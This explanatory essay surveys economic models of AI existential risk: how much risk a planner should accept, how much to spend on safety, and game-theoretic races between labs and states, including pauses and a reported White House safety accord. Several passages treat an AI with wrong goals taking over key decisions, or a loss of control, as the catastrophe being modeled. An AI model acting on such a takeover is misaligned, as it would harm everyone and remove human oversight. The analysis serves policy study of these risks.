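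Jones admits that his planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, the same equivalence that troubled Bostrom's critics. He also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* adds pauses for safety work and allows for growth without AI, and both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk. The first results on pauses came from faulty code. In the corrected results, some pause is best in certain cases.

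### A planner who tolerates almost nothing

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper they first circulated in 2025, ask nearly the same question and get a far more cautious answer. They consider an AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. Such an AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. It then has the wrong goals from the start with probability p₃, or has good goals at first but cannot correct them later, with probability p₄. The chance of doom is

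p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

which is 19 percent if every probability is one half. Growiec and Prettner don't try to forecast these numbers. They ask what risk a benevolent planner would tolerate if a takeover that went well raised growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year.

With a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, which the paper considers realistic, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. The planner accepts certain extinction only if it is at least 196 years away. If the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner refuses the AI. Curvature again matters greatly, with the tolerated immediate risk falling from 45 percent when γ is 1 to about 1 in 87,000 when γ is 2.

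Jones's planner accepts a 5 to 7 percent risk when γ is 2 and lifespan does not increase. Most of the gap between this result and Growiec and Prettner's comes from how they value life. Jones values a year of life at 6 years of consumption, whatever γ is. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption and derive the value of life from that. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption when γ is 1, 430 when it is 1.5, and 47,000 when it is 2.

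At American consumption levels, valuing a year of life at 430 years of consumption puts it at about $17 million. US agencies use about $10 million for a whole life. Replacing Growiec and Prettner's value with Jones's value of 6 raises the tolerated risk at γ = 1.5 from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent, and at γ = 2 to about 8 percent. One could defend a much higher value by arguing that extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths. Growiec and Prettner mention evolutionary reasons for fearing shared risks more than individual ones, but they don't base their value of life on that argument. Their 0.28 percent should carry little weight until someone justifies the value of life behind it.

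The planner's discount rate matters most when the catastrophe comes late. With γ = 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 118 years away at a discount rate of 5 percent, or 3,567 years away at 0.2 percent. For an immediate gamble, the effect depends on the curvature of the utility function. Lowering the rate from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the tolerated risk from 34 to 88 percent with log utility, but cuts it from 0.28 to 0.08 percent when γ is 1.5. With log utility, the gap between fast and slow growth keeps widening, and a patient planner gives more weight to the later gains. When γ is 1.5, utility has a ceiling that even slow growth eventually approaches, so a patient planner has little reason to gamble on getting there sooner.

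Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders and heads of AI labs would probably make the real decision, and that they may be unusually tolerant of risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones raises the same possibility about entrepreneurs. If they are right, the log row of Jones's first table describes the decision-makers, and the lower rows describe most of the people who would bear the risk.

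### Is stopping safe?

Jones's planner faces no further danger after switching the AI off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, dispute this picture of stagnation. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would still be there. In their basic model the hazard δ(A) depends on the level of technology A, and total risk over all time is

∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Faster progress makes dA/dt larger, so the world spends less time at each dangerous level. Suppose one stretch of technology carries a hazard of 0.5 percent a year. If the world takes 100 years to pass through it, the chance of catastrophe is 39 percent. If it takes 50 years, the chance is 22 percent. If the world stops partway, it faces the hazard forever, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

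Growth also makes people willing to pay more for safety, for the same reason that v rises in Jones's model. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner can give up some consumption to lower the hazard. The planner gives up little when society is poor but a lot once it is rich, so the hazard can first rise and then fall as technology advances. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea in economics that some social harms rise and then fall with income.

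This is a good objection to treating a permanent halt as free of risk. It is a weaker argument for speeding up AI in particular, because the result assumes that all technologies speed up together. In one of the paper's examples, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while everything else accelerates, and this makes certain a catastrophe that humanity might otherwise have avoided.

The risk may also come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But if doing them closer together makes each one more dangerous, the safest growth rate is finite but still above zero, according to a passage from the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). That version's abstract adds that this rate "may easily be high". The rate is for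 technology as a whole, so a lab can't use it to work out how fast to build its next model.

### A budget instead of a stopping date

No government or lab can choose Jones's T, because someone would have to run AI everywhere for 4.5 years, switch it all off, and keep the wealth. Jones sets aside how a shutdown could happen. In later work, he asks how much a country should spend on making AI safer if AI is coming anyway, which is a question a finance ministry could use.

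Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, derives this rule for the share of income s:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is now the one-time risk that remains, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000, V is about 180. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so the share of GDP is a little under 1.8 percent.

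The full model allows for diminishing returns to spending on risk reduction. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives results between 5.9 and 23.2 percent, or 29.5 percent if the planner also counts one future generation. Across 10 million simulations with random inputs, the average is 8.1 percent, but in a third of them the best amount is zero because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

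These shares are too high because the calculation values a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one year. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, less than a third of the cost. With consistent units, the best baseline spending is zero.

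There is again a case for large spending if the risk is higher. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, with his other inputs unchanged and the units corrected, the best level of spending is about 8 percent of GDP. Large spending could also be justified if the first safety projects are much more effective than the baseline assumes, which is plausible in a neglected field.

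A break-even test avoids most of these assumptions. In his slides, Jones says that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, is straightforward to justify. That is about $290 per American each year, or $2,900 over a decade. At $10 million a life, a decade of that spending breaks even if it lowers each person's chance of dying by 0.03 percentage points. According to Gilson (2026), Jones now recommends spending at least 1 percent of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, which would need to lower the risk by about 0.09 points over a decade to break even.

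A government could work with such a test far more easily than with a run time. A legislature votes on budgets every year, so it can start small and spend more only if the first programs work. Officials already put prices on deaths, and on carbon emissions through the social cost of carbon. They wouldn't need to take a view on the distant future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, while acting on arguments about future generations would require sacrifices that no democracy could impose. Knowing what to buy is the hard part, and Jones leaves open whether the money should go to safety research, to a slower pace, or to narrower AI for uses such as medicine.

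The amount worth spending changes again when one country pays to reduce a risk that everyone faces. If the United States counts only Americans, it needs the 0.03-point reduction to justify $100 billion a year. An equally rich country per person with a tenth of the population would need 0.3 points to justify the same outlay, even though a given reduction benefits the world equally whichever country pays for it. Each government will therefore tend to spend less than a world planner would want. In Jones's risk formula, an extra dollar also achieves less when others have already spent a lot, so each government has a reason to wait for others to spend first.

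That same feature makes it safer for one country to fund safety research alone than to pause alone, since a lone pause can put a less careful lab ahead. A country's safety research does more good per dollar if no other country contributes, provided that labs elsewhere use it. The advantage shrinks if the country raises the money through a tax on AI chips, as Jones suggests, because a tax in one country gives developers a reason to build their data centers in another.

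## A race between labs: a rule for all compared with restraint by one

The planners in Bostrom's and Jones's models have no rivals. In a race model, each of several labs makes its own choices, and the analyst solves for the equilibrium. Such a model can compare the effects of a rule for all labs with those of one lab holding back alone.

### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind for AI, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind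 who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two balance when

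s = μ/(en)

and the chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. A high μ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting, which makes the race safer.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
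|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always adds risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams cut corners, and the best of many teams is rarely weak.

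Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. A leader that can see its rivals lowers its safety level to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so danger increases as the race gets closer. They suggest merging teams and building trust between them, but are more hesitant about secrecy because it can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

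"Racing to the Precipice" does not consider what one careful team could achieve alone, but its model can be used to work this out. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 that know nothing about capabilities. Both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. A rule requiring both to adopt full safety would remove the risk without changing who wins. If only one team takes full precautions and the other doesn't notice, the risk falls only to 44 percent. But if the other team sees the commitment, its best response is to raise its own safety level to 0.82, because it can now take more precautions and still have a good chance of winning. The risk then falls to 12 percent. Most of the benefit of restraint in this example comes from the rival's response.

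### The hurdle for one more month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs choose their speed instead of their level of safety. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs picks a research share, the fraction of its compute that goes into making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to 22.

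The labs share the hazard, since a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the business of all. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When all N labs go at the same speed, each contributes 1/N of H. Waiting helps because safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year of that buildup cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64 percent. But waiting also exposes the world to each dangerous system for more months.

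If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B and one lab also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a given rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab that finishes at time T and wins with probability p has the expected payoff

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

where r is the monthly discount rate.

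Let V be the value of a month, meaning the amount by which cumulative hazard falls when every lab takes one month longer. Under a common rule, a month's delay raises the logarithm of the labs' joint payoff by V and lowers it by r. Nobody's odds of winning change, because everyone is equally late. So the month is worth taking if

V > r

A lab that delays alone removes only its own part of the hazard, which is worth V/N to it. It loses r to discounting, and its chance of the prize falls by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Dividing the value of that lost chance by what the lab expects to have if all goes well gives κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the whole industry's value. The lab therefore waits only if V/N > r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or

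V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize worth half the industry's value, the hurdle for delay is 0.25 percent a month under a common rule and 8.3 percent a month for a racing lab. At racing speed, a month's delay by all three labs would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points, but a lab deciding alone would still not want to slow down.

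Gan derived the 8.3 percent by assuming that racing labs put half their compute into research and choosing the κ that makes them do so, not by measuring how competitive the industry is. The 18-month takeoff and its 75 percent catastrophe probability come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's results therefore apply to a race this fast and this dangerous.

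### One lab stops

| Case | Research share | Takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | about 20 months at the other two | 57% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

When one lab cuts its research share to the level that would be best under a common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, which Gan reports as 27 percent of the reduction achieved by the common rule. Milder restraint by one lab gives similar fractions. If one lab cuts its research share to 10 percent, the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three labs do.

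Most of the 18-point fall in risk comes directly from the lab that stops. If its rivals had kept to 50 percent research, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent. The rivals slow down a little because a lab that finishes four years late has little chance of winning. Each of them then has a nearly even chance, and another month's lead adds slightly less to its expected payoff than before. Their response is much weaker than in the two-team example from Armstrong's model, where the careful team's commitment removed most of its rival's reason to take risks.

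In Gan's formulas, a lab that stops alone has almost no chance of the prize but a better chance of surviving. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's roughly doubles. Under a common rule, each of the three labs would expect more than three times what it gets from racing, so even labs that care only about money should want the rule. But each would also have an incentive to break it, because a lab that secretly returned to 50 percent research while the others complied would raise its expected payoff by about 40 percent. Doing so would also raise the probability of catastrophe from 6 to 40 percent.

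### How much is 18 points?

Gan is right that, in his model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. This is an odd reason for a lab not to hold back, because no lab can choose the common rule on its own. A lab that counts the world's losses has to compare 57 percent with 75 percent, and if the catastrophe would kill everyone, the difference is equivalent to about 1.5 billion lives.

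One lab's near-stop also delays the two remaining labs by only about two months, while the common rule delays everyone by more than four years. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, about 10 percent of the people alive today would die during the longer delay and about 0.4 percent during the shorter one. The common rule is still much better overall, since it removes 69 points of risk. But a government may be unable to impose a four-year delay. One lab's near-stop achieves about two thirds as much as a rule that delays the takeoff by at most a year.

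The direction of the effect is less certain than its size suggests. In the invented example of a lone pause, a less careful lab took the lead and the pause did slight harm. This cannot happen in Gan's model because all the labs are equally careful. If a more careful lab that contributes only a tenth of the hazard nearly stopped while its rivals continued at 50 percent research, the risk would fall from 75 to about 71.5 percent. But its absence might also make the rivals more dangerous, for instance because customers and regulators would no longer have a safer product to compare theirs with. Stopping would do harm if this raised the rivals' hazard by more than about 11 percent. For a lab of average carefulness, the rivals' hazard would have to rise by nearly half before stopping did harm.

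The case for restraint is weakest for the labs most likely to consider it. The industry raises a slightly different objection. Gan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a lab that slows down may lose commercial leadership to a rival. Whether that loss also harms the world depends on how careful the rival is.

The result also depends on which labs' systems can cause a disaster. In Armstrong's model, only the winner's can. If that were true here and the rivals still slowed to 35 percent research, the risk would fall by about 4 points instead of 18, because one lab's decision to stop would not itself reduce the danger.

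On the other hand, an altruistic lab could do more than Gan's model allows. In the model, the compute it frees goes to customers. If the lab instead moved all of that compute into safety research, its safety knowledge would grow more than twice as fast, according to his learning curve, and it could publish the results for its rivals to use.

### Whose optimum is the common rule?

Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff. It leaves out what customers gain from better AI and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe, so it is not a global welfare model. But its hurdle happens to be close to the one in Bostrom's global welfare model. The labs' discount rate is 0.25 percent a month, and Bostrom's planner loses about 2.5 percent of the people alive today for each year of delay, or about 0.2 percent a month.

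A planner with a higher hurdle would still slow down a great deal. In Gan's other cases, a hurdle of 0.75 percent a month leads to a 55-month takeoff with a 12 percent risk. A hurdle of 2.75 percent a month, which means losing about a third of the future's value with each year of delay, leads to a takeoff of about 37 months with a 33 percent risk.

The contest for the prize does more to keep the labs fast than their failure to count all the hazard they add. If speed no longer affected who wins the prize, the labs' hurdle would be 0.75 percent, and this change alone would close 91 percent of the gap between racing and coordination. If the contest remained but each lab counted all the hazard that its own speed adds, the hurdle would be 2.75 percent, which would close about 60 percent of the gap. An ideal liability rule would make labs count that hazard, but no court could collect damages after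 an extinction.

### What the numbers depend on

Safety learning matters most, because without it waiting only adds months of exposure, and labs would not slow down either in a race or under a common rule. In Gan's model, safety learning cuts the hazard by 64 percent a year. Bostrom assumes a similar rate for only about four months after AGI arrives, while Gan's labs sustain it for almost six years under the common rule. During that time, they spend less than a thousandth of their compute on research, and the takeoff finishes only because total compute grows about 2,900-fold. It is hard to believe that investors would pay for this growth while progress nearly stopped.

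When the assumed danger is lower, a common rule still reduces risk more than one lab's restraint, but the difference is smaller. Gan refits the model so that racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe. The common rule then lowers that probability to 3.8 percent, and the racing lab's hurdle is about 7 times the common one instead of 33 times. One lab's near-stop would lower the risk by 6 or 7 points before its rivals responded. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if this is done first and 20 percent if the labs already count the full hazard, so the contest is no longer clearly the main cause of the race.

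When two labs race, they put 11 percent of their compute into research and face a 53 percent risk, while four labs put in the maximum of 95 percent, finish in under 15 months and face an 81 percent risk. These figures assume that total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, each lab may slow down as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates. Both versions are consistent with Armstrong's advice to encourage mergers, at least on safety grounds.

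A limitation of the model is that no value of κ makes labs settle on 50 percent research if a takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and labs have more reason to hurry through. With κ held at 0.075, labs race at maximum speed if the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months. If it lasts 36 months, they choose 33 percent research, and the risk is 66 percent.

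The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep it for the whole takeoff, so they cannot respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. By contrast, high risk is enough to rule out racing in a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh.

### Publishing every finding

Gan finds one other way to reach the common rule's pace. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all labs work from the same frontier. A lab that speeds up then speeds up its rivals equally and gains no advantage over them. Its research also adds to the danger at every lab, so it bears the full hazard instead of a third of it. Its hurdle therefore falls to r, as under the common rule.

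Real open-source releases are far from this ideal. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps a lead during the delay, and a lab that does some research in private can still pull ahead. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the published findings too. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the model omits the danger that criminals or terrorists misuse what the labs publish.

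In Armstrong's model, if teams know they are equally capable but each can still get ahead by skimping on safety, the leader's margin Δ is zero, and so is its safety level. A partial version of the rule could therefore go very badly. Sharing findings makes labs equally capable, but it slows them only if no lab can then race ahead alone.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

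- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

The Accord is voluntary, though its text allows that laws might follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

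The companies have since agreed that by December 31 each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

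None of these commitments limits speed, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much from a month's lead as before. Its hurdle stays at 8.3 percent, and the race continues at the same pace. Writing the four layers into law would not change this.

The Accord could still make the race safer if audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute. The catastrophe probability would then fall from 75 to about 54 percent, a slightly larger drop than one lab achieves by nearly stopping. The drop would be larger still if the labs didn't respond to the lower danger by raising their research share to 75 percent. However, the Accord does not require any particular amount of safety research, and Gan's model cannot show whether audits would lead labs to do more of it.

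A promise by all the labs to slow down would also need checking, because a lab could gain a lot by secretly speeding up. An outside auditor with access to a lab's computing records might detect this, but the Accord sets no limit on the pace of development for the auditor to check.

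## When self-interest is enough to slow a race

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. "I think so," he said. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what such coordination would take. The labs in Gan's model would also welcome a common rule, but each would then have a reason to break it. In some other models, labs or countries keep to a slower pace without enforcement because a disaster would ruin them too, and because they know that if they sped up, a rival would do the same.

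### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. When the more advanced firm goes above it, both firms face a hazard that can grow with the distance, and a disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Until then, firm i earns

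e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. Progress at full speed raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, which is smaller than α. The firms care only about profit.

If both firms pace themselves along the threshold, profits grow at g(α − β) without danger. If both race, profits grow at α − β but the firms face a hazard λ. The size of λ determines which outcomes are equilibria. The last column applies the formulas to an invented case in which α is 6 percent a year, β is 3 percent, and safety advances at half the top speed of development.

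| Equilibrium | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing | λ < (1 − g)(α − β) | below 1.5% a year |
| Racing or pacing | between the two cutoffs | 1.5% to 3% a year |
| Only pacing | λ > (1 − g)α | above 3% a year |

The lower cutoff is how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both pace. If the hazard is smaller than that, racing is worthwhile even when the rival races too. The upper cutoff is the profit growth, (1 − g)α, that a leader gives up by slowing to the speed of the threshold when its rival will race regardless. In return, the leader avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. If the hazard exceeds the upper cutoff, the leader slows down out of self-interest, and mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard varies with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same.

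With a hazard of 2 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent, mutual pacing is worth 11.8 years of today's profit to each firm, and mutual racing is worth 11.1. Both firms prefer mutual pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt.

If firms consider only their own interests, racing would still be the only equilibrium here at a hazard of 1.4 percent a year, or about 13 percent over a decade. Few of the planners in earlier sections would accept that risk for a modest rise in growth. Firms that counted some of society's losses would slow down at lower hazards.

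Faster safety research favors pacing, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. If safety advanced at three quarters of top speed in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.75 and 1.5 percent, and a 2 percent hazard would rule out racing. The effect is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and grows with distance past the threshold, because faster safety research then also makes racing less dangerous by keeping racing firms closer to the threshold.

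When one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up and the leader must decide when to stop. The leader's best plan is to race until it is a certain distance above the threshold, then pause until either safety or the rival catches up. That distance can be zero, so the leader pauses at once, or infinite, so it never pauses. Racing longer raises profit and preserves the lead, but adds danger and lengthens the wait afterward.

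Tied firms that are already above the threshold face a similar choice. In the example with a 2 percent hazard, they will wait for safety to catch up if that takes less than about 1.8 years. If it takes longer, they will race forever, even though they would have paced themselves if they had started at the threshold. Self-interest therefore slows a race more reliably before a safety gap opens than after.

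### What a rival cannot see

Pacing works only if a firm that speeds up expects its rival to notice. Labs use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between building a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival sees anything. By the time the rival starts racing too, it cannot close that lead.

How much secrecy pacing can survive depends on the danger. With the same invented numbers and a hazard of 2 percent, pacing holds for lags of up to 4.6 years. At 1.6 percent, just above the lower cutoff, the longest lag is under ten months. Above 3 percent, pacing is possible with any lag, but mutual racing is an equilibrium too, so high danger no longer guarantees restraint. (Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium for this part, which makes it easier for racing to qualify.)

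They suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, could work inside labs and report on progress before release. This would matter most where danger is only just high enough to support pacing. This version also makes the questionable assumption that undeployed models carry no risk, when a real system could cause a disaster from inside the lab. Secret racing would then threaten the rival before it could respond.

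More transparency can make a race worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, a firm that stops can never restart, its rival learns of the stop after a random delay, and each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If the firms have little trust that their rival is willing to stop, both race until a disaster occurs. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms will almost certainly stop. At intermediate trust, slightly faster detection can eliminate the outcome in which both stop immediately, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Even faster detection restores that outcome. A partial inspection scheme could therefore be worse than none. However, this result depends on stopping being irreversible, and a pause in training can be reversed.

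### From firms to countries

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states competing to build superintelligence. Each chooses either a moratorium, with a safety level of 1, or a race, with a safety level s of 0.85. If the winner raced, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s, or 15 percent. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. When both choose the same policy, the front-runner wins with probability

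P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes. A state that races while the other pauses gains as much ground as an extra 0.15 of lead would give it.

Let p be a state's chance of winning when both choose the same policy, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. The state will match its rival's pause if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − p) − 1

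and it will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − p) − 1

The laggard has a smaller p, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will do either. Like a weak team in Armstrong's model, it has little to lose by gambling.

Suppose W = 1, so the loser gets nothing, and Δ and σ are both 0.1. The front-runner wins 73 percent of the time if both states choose the same policy. It will match a pause if C is at least 0.4 and pause alone if C is at least 4.3. The laggard will match a pause if C is at least 2.8 and pause alone if C is at least 13.4. If C is 3, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the front-runner's first.

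| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Front-runner pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.10, 0.25 |
| Front-runner races | 0.37, −0.34 | 0.17, −0.22 |

Each state does best by copying the other, so it is an equilibrium for both to pause and also for both to race. The front-runner needs less trust than the laggard does. It should pause if it thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that the laggard will, while the laggard has to be at least 86 percent sure that the front-runner will pause.

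Small changes to these inputs lead to different outcomes:

- If C is below 2.8, the laggard races whatever happens, and so the front-runner races too.
- If C is above 4.3, the front-runner pauses whatever happens, and the laggard's best reply is to pause as well.
- If C stays at 3 but the lead doubles to 0.2, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- If the uncertainty σ doubles instead, the laggard matches a pause once C reaches 1.2, and at a C of 1.4 a mutual pause becomes the only equilibrium.

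A state that regards losing control of AI as five times as bad as victory is good would not seem especially timid. But the model makes a moratorium unusually attractive, because one of the states still wins the race under a mutual pause, and does so without risk. Suppose instead that a pause stopped development and left both states where they are. A state that broke the pause would then be certain to win the race. With a 15 percent risk of losing control, winning is worth 0.40 when C is 3, so each state would keep to the pause only if it valued the status quo at more than 0.40, or two fifths of a safe victory.

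Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, and point to polls, open letters and the new AI safety institutes. These show growing concern among researchers and the public, but they give little evidence of how leaders would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival, which is what C measures.

### When waiting buys nothing

A worse catastrophe makes a pause more likely in both of these models. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π, in which case the first to deploy gains V. If it fails, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

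Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Each player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels, so players deploy once V reaches I/π, however bad the catastrophe would be. A planner who counts both players' losses would wait until V reaches [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π. If I is 1, π is 85 percent and D is 10, the competitors deploy when V reaches 1.2, and the planner waits until it reaches 4.7. Doubling D raises the planner's threshold to 8.2 but doesn't change the competitors' threshold.

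The result depends on what happens to a player that waits. Tan assumes that the rival then deploys a system that is just as likely to fail, so waiting prevents nothing. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q, and that otherwise nobody does and both players get zero. A player should now deploy only if V is at least

[I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D]/π

and D drops out only when q is exactly 1. With the numbers above, the threshold rises from 1.2 when the rival is certain to deploy to 2.1 when the chance is one half, and to 2.9 when the rival will not deploy at all.

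Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, but that alone can't explain the difference, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms are also in the middle of a race. Those firms slow down because a rival can see them do it and has its own reasons to slow down in return. Tan's assumption fits the last weeks before a rival launches a finished system much better than the years of development before that.

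Tan argues that if inspections show a rival is far from deployment, the leader can wait. But if they show that one side is close, the other may launch an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a promise to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 37.5 percent of it would delay deployment until the planner's threshold.

Concern for safety can also speed up the race. Suppose a player thinks its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 85 percent. It would deploy at a V of 0.6, compared with 1.1 if it thought both were 90 percent safe, and a larger D would make it hurry more. An altruistic lab could reason this way. If both labs think they are the safer one, both hurry, although at least one of them is wrong.

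### Commitments and free-riding

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off, according to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work. If the firm could quietly reverse its commitment, its rivals would have no reason to slow down. Armstrong's two-team example works the same way, but the rivals in Gan's model respond only a little. A lab should therefore not count on a large response without evidence about its particular rivals.

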